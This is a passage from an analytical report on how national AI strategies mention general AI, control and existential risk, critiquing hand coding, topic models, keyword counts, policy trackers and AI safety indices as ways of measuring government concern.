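The 12 strategies are also unusually similar. Nine are European, if Russia counts as European, and four of those are Nordic. None are from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The Dutch and Norwegian strategies use definitions from the same European institutions. Nordic governments agreed to cooperate on AI in a 2018 declaration, which Denmark cites in its strategy, so their texts may have influenced each other.

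Ten of the 12 published their first document between 2017 and 2019. A government writing its strategy in 2022 could copy definitions that other countries had published over several years, and it had more capable AI systems to describe. Either factor could have made mentions of general AI more common, but a government that could adopt existing European ethical principles might have skipped the definitions.

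A strategy's length also affects what it mentions, as with Canada's five-paragraph passage. Finland's experts might not have given their forecast if the steering group had aimed for eight pages of text, as Sweden's ministry did, instead of 133.

Nine of the 14 documents counted are English versions of texts from countries that govern in another language: two each from Estonia and Finland, and one each from Germany, Norway, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. An English version may be shorter than the original, as the Estonian experts' version was, and the missing part could mention general AI.

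### Control wording without general AI

Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands all wanted AI to be safe or trustworthy, but none used a term for general AI in the text the count covers. Only Denmark's government clearly demanded that people stay in charge. It wrote that AI "cannot, and should not, replace people or make decisions for us", and gave the example of a physician who still makes the final diagnosis. The words "should not" state a rule that would still apply to a general AI, even if systems better than those of 2019 made "cannot" false.

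The Danish government also wanted to place the same requirements on algorithms as on employees. The comparison is limited, because an employee can be held responsible for a mistake, while one of Denmark's six ethical principles requires that responsibility rest with human beings. Another principle, explainability, includes being able to "control and restore" data and the logic behind a decision. This control over records would help someone investigate a bad decision afterwards but not stop a system that was making one.

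Sweden's ministry said developers should build in safety from an early stage and design systems carefully "to prevent them from doing harm", and that algorithms should be transparent and comprehensible. The Swedish text doesn't require that anyone be able to overrule a system or switch it off, so this is safety wording, and the table does not count it as control wording. According to AI Watch, the Dutch government wanted AI in its own agencies to be human-centric and trustworthy, and planned to encourage impact assessments, audits and certification. Those checks can keep a bad system out of use, but they don't give officials the power to reverse its decisions.

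Counting wording about control does not change the total of eight countries, because the four that use it (China, Denmark, Norway and Russia) also mention general AI. If a passage must use a recognised name for general AI, Denmark drops out and the total falls to seven, but counting wording about control restores Denmark and the total of eight.

Broader criteria have a much larger effect on the number of governments that appear worried. Two countries have risk mentions. Counting wording about control adds China, Denmark and Norway, for a total of five. Also counting "safe", "trustworthy" and "human-centred" would add Sweden, the Netherlands and Finland, for a total of at least eight. Nearly every strategy commits the government to ethical AI, so a test that loose would soon include almost every country.

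## What the text-analysis studies measured

Other researchers have analysed between 31 strategies and more than 200 policy documents per study, far more than the 14 in the count. Most aimed to compare what governments planned to fund, teach and regulate. None created a category for general AI, existential risk or loss of control, so their results can't show how many strategies mention any of the three.

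Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* that none of the official documents they examined, from 11 countries and the European Union, addresses general AI, but at least three of the documents they list do.

The studies use three main methods. In hand coding, people read each text and record which subjects it covers. In a keyword count, a computer counts words that the researchers chose beforehand. A topic model uses statistics to sort the words of many documents into a fixed number of recurring themes.

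### Coding strategies by hand

Faveri and Bhasin did the most detailed hand coding. They first read their 74 strategies to draw up a list of 84 subjects, grouped into goals, approaches (the means of reaching a goal) and principles. Then they reread every strategy, copied out the passages that matched a subject, and marked each subject as present or absent. Apart from research and ethics, which nearly every strategy covers, the most common goals were building national capacity (61 strategies) and becoming a leader in AI (59). Only 23 strategies had human rights as a goal, and only 15 had national security. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2017 to 2022, and the latest are from 2025.

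The three codes that come closest to the dangers of general AI are "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Britain's 2021 promise to assess the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI would fit the last of these, as would a promise to check recruitment software for bias, and the spreadsheet would record both as a 1 in the same column.

The codebook's division into goals, approaches and principles explains why general AI has no code better than rarity alone does, since there are codes for "Use Media" and "Collective Debate", which few strategies mention. A mention of general AI that sets a strategy's scope fits none of the three categories. A mention of it as a goal should have fitted, and Russia's strategy, which told the country's researchers to aim at general AI, was available in English. Faveri and Bhasin may have treated that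 instruction as ordinary support for research. They suggest that future codebooks should cover AI safety frameworks, which governments now emphasise more.

A study of 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021 asked a narrower question, which was what governments said they would do. Its researchers collected 41 strategies from three public databases. They left out seven because they could find no English text, and those of France, Spain and Slovakia because these covered more than AI. They then marked every passage about a task for government and grouped the marks into thirteen functions of the state:

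- human capital, meaning education, training and the recruitment of experts
- ethics
- research and development
- regulation
- data
- support for the private sector
- use of AI in the public sector
- public awareness
- digital infrastructure
- national security
- national challenges, such as health care and farming
- international cooperation
- financial support

Human capital appeared in all 31 strategies. Ethics, research and regulation each appeared in 24, and national security appeared in eight. The British strategy covered 11 functions, more than any other.

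A passage on general AI could have fallen under a few of these functions. Regulation covered proposals to assess risks and monitor the effects of AI on society, and national security covered defence, policing and cybersecurity. The British promise to consider "narrow and more general AI" as a security issue might have counted under either heading, but neither would distinguish it from a plan for border checks. A passage that gives the government nothing to do would not count, which excludes the German box on strong AI and the Norwegian and Indian remarks that general AI is a long way off.

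The two hand-coded studies give somewhat different figures even for common subjects. Ethics appears in 77 per cent of the strategies in the smaller study and 92 per cent in the larger one, while national security appears in 26 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The larger study includes newer strategies, which may explain some of the difference. Different definitions probably explain the rest. The smaller study put human-rights safeguards and ethical codes under ethics and gave data its own heading, while Faveri and Bhasin counted respect for privacy as part of ethical use.

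### How grouping countries removes uncommon subjects

In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, compared 34 countries' strategies by hand-coding six aspects of each plan. One aspect, AI governance, has six components: security, regulations, social inequality, risks, intellectual property, and interoperability (whether systems work together). The researchers recorded whether each plan discussed each component, then sorted the countries into high, medium and low groups, assigning each country to the group whose typical profile was nearest to its own.

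A warning about general AI would clearly fit only the "risks" component, which does not distinguish it from other warnings. Germany, China, Russia and the United Kingdom are all in the high group, whose profile includes all six components. Sweden is in the medium group, whose profile also includes risks. The United Kingdom and Russia warned about general AI, Germany excluded it, and Sweden never mentioned it.

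Grouping also discards information that the coding collected. Suppose a plan discusses only regulations and risks. It differs in one component from the low group's profile, which contains only regulations, and in two from the medium group's profile, which contains security, regulations, social inequality and risks. If distance is the number of components that differ, the country goes into the low group, and the published result does not show that its plan discusses risks.

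Something like this probably happened to defence. Denford and colleagues wrote that no country planned to use AI in its defence industry, but found this hard to believe because the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85 per cent of federal AI spending in 2022. China's 2017 plan also has a whole section on cooperation between the military and civilian industry. If only a minority of plans discussed defence, it would be missing from all three typical profiles, and readers would conclude that no plan mentioned it. General AI would be at least as likely to be missing, even if the researchers had made it a separate component.

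Some of the broader conclusions are doubtful too. Denford and colleagues describe China, India and Japan as focused mainly on the promise of AI, and the United States as much more concerned with its perils. Yet they put China in the high group for governance, with the United States, and found that India discussed all four of their components of algorithmic management (ethics, bias, transparency and trust). The contrast may still be right, but it must rest on how much or how firmly each government wrote about a subject, and their coding recorded only whether the subject was present.

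*Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, an earlier Brookings commentary, looked for five outcomes: research, data, algorithmic ethics, governance and the use of AI in public services. General AI could have appeared only under governance. The commentary reported that democracies did more than authoritarian countries to address ethics and governance, but in the later analysis Russia is in the high group for both algorithmic management and governance.

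The earlier commentary sorted what governments wrote by whether they meant to convey it and whether outside evidence supported it, a method that would suit mentions of general AI. It compared this to buying a used car, where a seller who praises the car but refuses a warranty gives the buyer reason to doubt the praise. None of the other studies checks a government's statements against evidence from outside the documents.

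### How a topic model works

The study of 31 strategies also used a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), as did the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023), published with the Stimson Center. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. For example, a strategy might be 60 per cent about education and 40 per cent about regulation, and the education topic would give "school" a high probability and "liability" a very low one.

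The researchers don't tell the computer what the topics are. A typical analysis has six steps:

1. The researchers clean the text. They reduce words to a basic form and delete common ones such as "the" and "and".
2. The computer counts how often each word occurs in each document. From here on it ignores the order of the words.
3. The researchers choose the number of topics.
4. The computer assigns every occurrence of every word to a topic at random.
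5. It goes through the occurrences one at a time and reassigns each, repeating the process until the pattern settles.
6. The researchers read the most probable words in each topic and give the topic a name.

The fifth step does most of the work. In the usual version, called Gibbs sampling, the probability of assigning an occurrence of word *w* in document *d* to topic *k* is proportional to

(n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

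Here n_dk is the number of other words in the document that currently belong to topic *k*, n_kw is the number of other occurrences of *w* in that topic across all documents, and n_k is the total number of words in the topic. V is the number of different words in the collection, and α and β are small constants that keep any probability from being zero.

The topic model tends to assign a word to a topic that is already common in its document and contains other copies of the same word. If "teacher" and "school" keep occurring in the same strategies, they usually end up in the same topic. After many rounds, the topics change from random groupings into groups of words that often occur together.

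Singh and colleagues write that the method also uses the words around each word. Standard LDA uses only which words occur in the same document, so it cannot distinguish "people must control AI" from "AI must control people".

### Why a topic model misses a rare subject

Suppose a collection of 31 strategies, each 20,000 words long, contains a single sentence about general AI, 25 words long. That sentence is 0.004 per cent of the collection's 620,000 words. In a topic model with three topics of equal size, each topic would contain about 207,000 words. For an average topic to be as small as the sentence, the model would need 24,800 topics.

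Even if each of the 31 strategies contained one sentence about general AI, those sentences would total 775 words, or 0.125 per cent of the text. An average topic would be that small only in a model with 800 topics. A model with three topics would therefore look almost the same whether every government included such a sentence or none did.

Suppose that "superintelligence" occurs once in the collection. Then n_kw is zero for every topic, and the second part of the formula is nearly equal for topics of similar size. The first part therefore determines the assignment, and the word goes to whichever topic is already common in its document. In a strategy mostly about regulation, it would probably be grouped with the vocabulary of regulation, ranked far below the words that researchers look at when they name the topic.

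Cleaning the text can remove references to general AI even before the modelling starts. The researchers who modelled the 31 strategies deleted "AI" because it occurred too often to be informative, along with standard abbreviations. "AGI" might therefore disappear altogether. "General AI" would become "general" and "strong AI" would become "strong", so neither could be told apart from the same words in phrases like "general public" and "strong economy".

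The way the number of topics is chosen also makes small subjects easy to miss. These researchers calculated four statistical measures of fit, then chose three topics because larger numbers gave results that were harder to interpret. Three topics were reasonable for a broad comparison of 31 governments, but too few to pick out a subject that occupies a sentence or two.

### What the topic models found

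In the study of 31 strategies, the three topics were "Control" (39 per cent of the text), "Development" (32 per cent) and "Promotion" (28 per cent). Control accounted for more than 70 per cent of the text in the strategies of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. Development accounted for more than 70 per cent in those of Japan, South Korea and Russia.

The "control" topic covers how the state sets ethical principles for AI, regulates it, manages data and protects national security. It has little to do with people's ability to stop a machine. Sweden's brochure scores very high for control but doesn't require that anyone be able to overrule a system. Russia's decree reserves certain decisions for people but is classed overwhelmingly under development. Using the topic to measure worry about loss of control would therefore rank Sweden far above Russia, although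 only the Russian text comes close to addressing it.

The researchers then averaged the shares from the topic model with those from their thirteen hand-coded functions. For Lithuania, the topic model gave 35 per cent to promotion and the hand coding gave 40, for an average of 37.5. Averaging reduced the influence of odd results from either method, but neither had a category for general AI, so the average did not measure it either. The United Kingdom was in the promotion group with Ireland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, among others, although its strategy had the clearest warning about general AI in the count.

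Singh and colleagues used a larger collection, which covers 54 countries and includes reports from ministries and commissions as well as national plans. The total is 213 documents in the summary but 221 in the methods chapter (54 national plans and 167 others). They ran the model on the national plans alone, on all the documents grouped by country, and on the 167 other documents individually.

Two runs of a topic model can produce different topics because each starts from a different random assignment. To address this known weakness, the study used ensemble LDA, which runs the model many times and keeps the topics that recur. This makes the main results more reliable but adds another obstacle to detecting rare subjects. If a small topic about advanced AI formed in one run, the procedure would probably discard it as a product of chance.

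The report lists the ten most probable words for 20 topics across the three levels. None of these 200 entries refers to general AI, superintelligence, extinction or control. "Attack", "harm" and "trustworthy" appear, but alongside words such as "vendor", "bias" and "GDPR" (the European data protection law), which suggests they refer to cybersecurity, discrimination and legal duties.

A topic can leave out much of a document's content, as the American result shows. The documents for the United States include the 2016 research plan, which has a passage on long-term effects. But the topic that dominates the American plans has "workforce", "dataset", "hardware" and "benchmark" among its top words, and none that refer to the long term.

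Some of the topics seem to reflect language as much as policy. Singh and colleagues translated non-English documents with Google Translate and similar tools. One of the top words in the Latin American topic is "axis", which they explain as a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, meaning objectives. The British spelling "centre" is a top word in three of the seven national topics, while the topic shared by the United States, China and Japan has no British spellings among its top words. The term "discussion paper" helps define the group that contains India, whose strategy was published as one. The grouping of Britain with India, Singapore and Malta may therefore partly reflect how officials in those countries write.

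Singh and colleagues argue that public fears about giving up rights and privacy to machines "need a reality check", and they warn against "unnecessary fear mongering" about AI. Their analysis can show that transport, education and data governance dominate what governments publish, but not whether officials shared the fears, because a few sentences expressing worry would not show up in the topics.

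### The claim that no document mentions general AI

Koundouri and colleagues, at the Athens University of Economics and Business, surveyed more than 2,500 academic papers and analyzed official documents. In their abstract, they state that general AI "is not addressed in anyone of the official AI documents" of the countries concerned. In their conclusion, they make the narrower claim that the term AGI does not appear in the AI laws they examined.

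The table of results is not evidence for or against either statement. It shows how often ten keywords appear, as a share of each document's words: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. AGI is not one of them, and the paper describes no search for it. The table covers ten countries and several international organisations but omits Russia, whose strategy names general AI.

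The choice of documents limits the finding further. For the United Kingdom, the appendix lists the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and a bill before the House of Lords, both from 2025, but not the 2021 strategy. For the United States it lists two government memoranda from April 2025, and for Japan a report and a bill from the same year. For China it lists rules on algorithms and generated content from 2022 onwards, but not the 2017 plan. The paper's text also mostly discusses recent policy. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the first wave of national strategies, most of which the appendix leaves out.

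The list includes four national strategies from 2017 to 2022. Those of India, Russia and Norway mention general AI, and the Norwegian text uses the abbreviation AGI. The appendix links to the English translation of the Russian decree that uses the words "artificial general intelligence". The fourth is the Canadian government's web page on its strategy.

The claim in the abstract is therefore wrong. The narrower claim about the term AGI could be consistent with the Indian and Russian texts if it covers only the abbreviation, but the Norwegian strategy contradicts it. Koundouri and colleagues might object that this strategy is not a law, but it is the only Norwegian document in their appendix, so the Norwegian figures in their table must come from it.

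The researchers acknowledge that they had no consistent operational definition of AGI, meaning a rule for deciding what counts as an instance of it. It is therefore unclear whether "strong AI", "universal artificial intelligence" or the Danish description of human-like AI counts as a mention. They say this makes it hard to judge whether current policies are adequate, but it makes it just as hard to establish that the documents never mention the subject.

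The paper suggests that the term may be missing because lawmakers think existing laws can cope with general AI, or that special laws will be necessary only once somebody has built it. Either reason could apply to the officials who wrote the memoranda and bills of 2025, but neither explains the strategies of India, Russia and Norway, which do mention general AI. At most, the finding suggests that some recent rules on AI do not use the abbreviation, and even that needs to be confirmed by a proper search.

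### What each method finds and misses

None of the published categories would have singled out a warning about general AI. The table gives the nearest category in each study.

| Study | Documents | Method | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 strategies | Hand coding | "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" |
| Study of 31 strategies | 31 strategies | Hand coding and topic model | Regulation or national security |
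| Denford and colleagues | Plans of 34 countries | Hand coding, then grouping | Risks, under AI governance |
| Brookings | 34 plans | Coding of outcomes, checked against outside evidence | AI governance |
| Singh and colleagues | 213 or 221 documents from 54 countries | Topic model | None |
| Koundouri and colleagues | Documents from 11 countries, the EU and other international bodies | Keyword counts | "Risk" and "safe" |

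A keyword count is the quickest way to find an explicit mention. A search for "general intelligence" would find the British sentence on non-aligned general AI in seconds. But a count can miss other forms of a word, even in English. Norway scores 0.000 per cent for "trustworthiness" in the table by Koundouri and colleagues, although its strategy has a chapter on trustworthy AI. A keyword count would also miss Denmark's passage, which does not name general AI.

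Word frequency can also mislead as a measure of importance. Australia's documents and the EU's AI Act both score 0.885 per cent for "risk", the highest figure in the table. The AI Act sorts systems into legal categories by risk, so the word recurs whenever a rule refers to a category, and its frequency is weak evidence of how worried anyone was.

Researchers coding by hand can recognise the Danish passage and tell a warning from a scoping mention, which the other methods can't do. But hand coding captures only what they have decided to record. Faveri and Bhasin's spreadsheet includes the text behind every decision, so another researcher could check their work, but it omits sentences that matched no code. Coders can also disagree about a passage. Having two people code the same texts separately would show how often, but Faveri and Bhasin do not describe such a check.

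A topic model can process hundreds of documents and group them in ways that nobody had thought to look for. Singh and colleagues used one to find overlaps between countries that a fixed list of categories might have hidden. But it is the wrong tool for finding who mentioned general AI, because the subject is a tiny share of the text and would remain so even with more documents.

The most suitable method would combine the first two: searching each strategy in its original language, and reading the chapters on definitions and ethics for descriptions that don't use the name. Reading everything would also be feasible. If the 68 strategies averaged 20,000 words, reading all 1.36 million words at 250 words a minute would take about 91 hours. Finding people who can read all the languages would be harder.

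## What the policy trackers and indices record

Policy trackers list what governments have published about AI, and indices score countries on what they have done about it. They cover many more countries than the 12 in the count, but none was designed to record which strategies mention general AI. Readers can still use the trackers to find the relevant documents. An index published in 2025 scores governments on their preparation for existential risk.

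### The CIFAR heat map

In his 2018 survey for CIFAR, Dutton sorted the measures in 18 strategies into eight policy areas: research, training of AI specialists, skills for the future of work, adoption by industry, ethical standards, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. He judged how much money and attention each strategy gave each area and showed the results as a heat map, with darker shades for stronger emphasis. The shades compare areas only within one country, so a pale square for one government can represent more spending than a dark square for another. Industry got the strongest emphasis in eight strategies and research in seven.

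A warning about general AI would hardly have changed the map, because a country was shaded under ethical standards only if its government created a body to write rules or funded research on explainable and transparent AI. The map would not have distinguished research towards general AI from other research. China's plan covers all eight areas, but the map does not show that it also lists general AI as a research topic.

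Dutton considered only what each government included when it first announced its strategy, so some of his documents differ from those in the count. For the United Kingdom he used the AI Sector Deal of 2018, which was published three years before the sentence on non-aligned general AI appeared. His Danish entry must also predate Denmark's 2019 strategy. In December 2018 he was still expecting Germany's funded strategy, so his German entry apparently predates the document with the box on strong AI.

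### The OECD's labels

Governments supply much of the OECD's database. Each country can appoint national contact points, who enter its policies through an online survey that the OECD has run since 2019. According to the *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, last updated in February 2023, the survey covers how a government coordinates its AI policy, follows the OECD's recommendations and responds to ethical challenges such as fairness, safety and accountability. For each policy, the contact point also enters the budget, the OECD principles the policy addresses and at least one of 25 "policy instruments".

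One of these instruments is "National strategies, agendas and plans", a label that helps users compile a list of strategies to read. It covers both Britain's strategy, which warns about general AI, and Sweden's, which never mentions it. A contact point could describe such a warning under ethical challenges, but the survey has no question about it.

The labels also affect whether a user finds the strategy. The OECD told contact points that an entry without a policy instrument is less likely to appear in searches. It also encouraged them to correct their country's outdated answers. Corrections keep the database current but make it a poor historical source, because someone may have rewritten the description of a 2019 strategy years later.

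The OECD has since replaced the database with a new platform. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reports over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, compared with over 800 from 69 contributors in February 2023. Entries now show who added and updated them, and when. For example, the platform's entry about itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), lists a contact point as the source in July 2025 and an OECD analyst as the editor that December. Researchers can therefore see whether a description dates from the period under study, but they still have to open the strategy itself to find a mention of general AI.

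### The National Strategy Radar

The National Strategy Radar seems a more promising place to look, because it comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to prevent large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The institute published it in December 2022 with the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which had built the software. The Radar uses a topic model that works paragraph by paragraph, according to *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022). Staff from both organisations then review the clusters of terms it finds and agree on their names.

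PwC's 2019 report *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* contains an earlier version, which lists 12 topics and the share of documents in each. Algorithmic governance had 18 per cent, followed by consumer protection and fairness (16), reskilling (14), national pre-eminence (12) and national security (10). The other seven topics had 6 per cent or less each: AI strategy, beneficial AI, research and development, academic partnership, ethical AI, business protection and innovation, and specialised AI technology.

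This list includes neither long-term safety nor general AI. "Beneficial AI" comes closest, but the name could cover almost any good use of the technology. Elsewhere in the same report, PwC's analysts list "Inability to detect/control rogue AI" among the risks to businesses and mention a "doomsday" scenario in which AI weapons threaten humanity's existence. They wrote that list of risks themselves, but they had to draw the Radar's topics from the governments' documents.

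The topics may have changed by 2022, when the model ran on a different collection. Yelizarova describes the new version but does not list its topics. Working by paragraph should help with short passages, because a paragraph on general AI is no longer averaged with the rest of a long strategy. The model would still need many similar paragraphs to form a topic. Yelizarova claims only that the Radar gives a "surface level understanding" and helps users decide what to read in full. It works well for that purpose, since users can filter documents by country, year and topic and then open them.

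### What the Global Index for AI Safety measures

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on six pillars, one of which is existential risk. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the team, which released the index on 7 February 2025.

| Pillar | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; recorded AI safety incidents |
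| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums |
| Governance instruments | Laws related to AI safety; technical and policy frameworks |
| Research | Publications and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | Involvement of governments, companies, academics and civil society in ten declarations, meetings and dialogues |
| Existential safety preemption | Governments' strategic approach to existential risk; companies' strategies for it |

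"Preemption" here means planning ahead to prevent an existential catastrophe. Government planning makes up 60 per cent of this pillar, and the researchers marked it "absent" in all 40 countries. The other 40 per cent depends on the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies' existential safety strategies in its 2024 AI Safety Index. Among US companies, Anthropic received a D+, OpenAI a D- and both xAI and Meta an F. Google DeepMind, which counts for the United Kingdom, received a D, and China's Zhipu AI an F.

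No country could therefore score more than 40 out of 100 on the pillar, and any differences between countries came entirely from the companies. Only three of the 40 countries had a graded company. Canada and France had none, although both have companies that build large AI models.

The mark of "absent" is harsh on Britain. Zeng and colleagues describe the pillar as covering "considerations" and "actions" as well as strategic planning, and the British government had warned about general AI in 2021 and set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The researchers did give credit for the institute, but under national institutions, and they counted the Bletchley Declaration under international participation. Separating these may avoid counting the same work twice, but it means that "absent" is more fairly read as finding no government with a strategy specifically for existential risk, not as finding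 that no government had done anything relevant.

The overall scores do not show this weakness. The United States came first with 76.0, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7), while Peru came last with 15.8. South Korea came fourth with 70.3, although it had no government strategy for existential risk and no graded company. If the six pillars have equal weight, as the pillars do in the team's related AGILE Index, a country that scored zero on existential risk could still score 83 overall.

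Existential risk also affects the score indirectly. One of the ten items under international participation is the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers recorded 29 of the 40 countries as taking part, apparently because someone from each had signed. This is the only item for which Russia received credit. Russia's score therefore reflects a statement signed by private individuals but not its government's 2019 warning about general AI.

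### Scoring institutions and counting words

Most of this index covers laws, institutes, research papers and signatures that existed by early 2025, whereas a word count shows what a government was willing to write in a particular year. Nearly all the safety institutions on the index's list date from November 2023 or later, so its scores are poor evidence of what governments thought before ChatGPT, even where they describe the later situation well.

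The table compares the two for the 11 countries in both. Estonia is not among the index's 40.

| Country | General AI in the strategy, 2017–2021 | Overall index score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Risk mention | 74.6 |
| China | Goal mention | 72.7 |
| Canada | None | 60.1 |
| Germany | Scoping mention | 49.4 |
| Netherlands | Open | 40.2 |
| India | Loose scoping mention | 27.5 |
| Russia | Goal mention and weak risk mention | 27.4 |
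| Norway | Loose scoping mention | 22.8 |
| Sweden | None | 21.9 |
| Finland | Loose scoping mention | 20.0 |
| Denmark | Scoping mention, without the term | 19.1 |

Excluding the Netherlands, the eight countries with a mention average 39 and the two without one average 41. Two countries are too few for a real comparison, but these figures show no link between a mention and stronger institutions later. Canada, which has no mention, set up a safety institute in November 2024.

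Zeng and colleagues counted China's cybersecurity law and Saudi Arabia's law against cybercrime as related to AI safety. They acknowledge that most of the laws they counted focus on cybersecurity and information security. A country could therefore gain points for AI safety with a law that has nothing to do with losing control of AI. Their text and appendix also give different lists of the nine countries that have both a law and a framework, with New Zealand in one and Singapore in the other.

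### What the AGILE Index changed in 2025

The Global Index for AI Safety is an offshoot of the AGILE Index, a broader project that compares how countries govern AI. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025), the second edition of the AGILE Index, extended the coverage from 14 countries to 40 and the number of indicators from 39 to 43. It came out five months after the safety index, but its indicators do not include existential risk. The closest of the new indicators counts publications on AI safety and security.

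Four indicators cover whether a country has released a national strategy and whether that strategy includes concrete plans, mentions training, and has an ethical component. The last was added in 2025. Each is scored either 0 or 100. All 40 countries had a strategy, so the first indicator no longer distinguishes between them.

The last two indicators test what a strategy mentions, and the researchers could easily add another for general AI. It would need to distinguish warnings about general AI from goals of developing it. The result would also depend on the choice of document. The AGILE researchers score the "latest or most representative" strategy, which for Britain in 2025 could well be the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* instead of the 2021 text.

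These scores change quickly with current policy. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China, mainly because it took a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including repealing President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The newer *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) relies less on the wording of strategies. Its researchers assess the quality of government frameworks, look for evidence that governments acted on them, and separately record government uses of AI that seriously threaten human rights.

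### How gaps pass from one tracker to the next

A country's strategy is missing from the OECD's database if its government sends no entry and the OECD's analysts don't add one. The Future of Life Institute downloaded the Radar's documents from that database in February 2022, so the strategy would also be missing from the Radar unless the institute's staff added it. Yelizarova (2022) warned in *Global AI Policy* that a country without a bubble on the map may still have documents on AI. The Radar could process only English, so it excluded any strategy without an English translation.

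Suppose that 50 of the 68 strategies were in the database and 40 of those had an English text. Even a perfect search of those 40 would leave 28 strategies unread, so the share of all 68 that mention general AI could fall anywhere in a range 41 percentage points wide. The unread strategies would also not be a random sample, because they would come disproportionately from governments that don't publish in English or don't report to the OECD.

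For the 2019 Radar, PwC drew on documents from across the web, including the Future of Life Institute's page, and cited the institute for the estimate that at least 27 countries had or were preparing a strategy. The institute later adopted PwC's tool. If the institute had missed a country in 2018, PwC could have repeated the omission, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

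Something similar may have happened in research on public consultation. *Missing Persons*, a study of whether governments involved citizens in their AI strategies, found 43 strategies as of October 2022 in a sample of 68 countries and the European Union. The sample size of 69 matches the number of contributors to the OECD database, which suggests that the sample came from there, though this could be a coincidence. The study's total of 43 strategies is well below Faveri and Bhasin's 68.

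In the safety index, a country could score for existential safety only if the Future of Life Institute had graded one of its companies. The institute was comparing leading AI companies, so it had no reason to cover every country. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) covers eight companies, still from only the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The report mentions that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was developing a plan for existential risk. If that plan earned a better grade, China's score could rise without any change in what its government does.

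When a country has neither current nor earlier data for an indicator, the AGILE Index estimates the score from the country's other results. A country with 80 and 60 on two indicators would receive 70 for a missing third, and readers could not tell from the final score that the 70 was an estimate.

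## Whether a mention shows concern

A count of mentions relies on what governments published under their own names, unlike an index that credits a country for statements by private individuals. But the count measures concern only if officials mention the risks that worry them and leave out those that don't.

### The case for counting mentions

A national strategy carries more authority than a speech or an interview because a president, cabinet or minister has usually approved it formally. Several officials have usually had the chance to delete any sentence it contains about general AI.

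Strategies are also easy to compare because they cover the same technology and have similar purposes. Ministers' remarks are much harder to compare, since what a minister says about general AI depends on who happened to ask.

Officials rarely mention general AI by accident, since they don't need the term to announce research grants or school courses. Sweden's ministry, for example, wrote its strategy without it. Warnings about general AI are even less likely to be accidental, because they could discourage investors.

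A warning is stronger evidence of concern if unworried governments rarely publish one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 governments are seriously worried about general AI, and that 30 per cent of the worried governments and 2 per cent of the others publish a warning. That gives 60 warnings from worried governments and 16 from the rest, so a government that publishes a warning has a 79 per cent chance of being worried. A government that publishes none has a 15 per cent chance, not much lower than the 20 per cent a researcher would have assumed before reading its strategy.

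A mention quickly becomes weaker evidence of concern when governments copy one another. If 10 per cent of the unworried governments include a warning because others have done so, they produce 80 warnings, and the chance that any one warning comes from a worried government falls to 43 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates, but as long as most worried governments leave the subject out and few unworried ones bring it up, a mention is much stronger evidence about a government's concern than the lack of one.

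### How a mention can mislead

Faveri and Bhasin, who compared strategies to see whether countries' policies are becoming more alike, offer a general reason to expect copying. They think the earliest publishers (Canada, China and Finland) set the vocabulary that later drafters adopted. The similarities grew faster after 2020. Faveri and Bhasin also warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without the commitments to back it up. They didn't trace any particular phrase from one strategy to another, and they leave the causes of the similarity to later research.

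Scoping mentions are more likely than warnings to have been copied. Drafters can find the contrast between strong and weak AI in any textbook, whereas the Russian and British warnings share no wording. Since November 2023 drafters have also been able to copy from an international text on catastrophic harm from AI, so a warning published after that date is weaker evidence of concern than one from 2021.

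The use of outside authors raises a similar doubt. Consultants prepared the Estonian experts' report and helped with the Indian paper. Singapore consulted even more widely for its second strategy, the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), which mentions "fears around the loss of control and existential risks". According to the foreword of ETHOS's *AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World* (2025), officials held 300 meetings and other exchanges with academics, technologists, industry leaders and governments to formulate the strategy. The Government of Singapore's *NAIS update* adds that 27 AI professionals with links to Singapore flew home in July 2023 to advise on it. One of these people may have raised existential risk, and the drafters may only have recorded that they had heard the argument.

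Even when a consultant wrote the sentence, the government decided whether to keep it. Estonia's cabinet dropped its experts' remarks on strong AI, which suggests that official approval can change what a strategy says. A consultant's sentence that stays in the approved text is still official policy, though it may not have been any official's idea.

Translation can hide a mention, as in the English version of China's plan, or create one that the drafters never wrote.

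Some aspirations received no funding. Russia's decree set no budget for general AI, and Britain's 2022 progress report did not mention the long-term commitments made in 2021. An unfunded warning can still be sincere, but it doesn't show how high a priority the risk was compared with the subjects that received money.

### What silence can hide

Since strategies are partly advertisements, officials who worry about general AI may prefer to say so elsewhere, such as in a defence plan, an intelligence assessment or a risk register (a government's list of the emergencies it prepares for).

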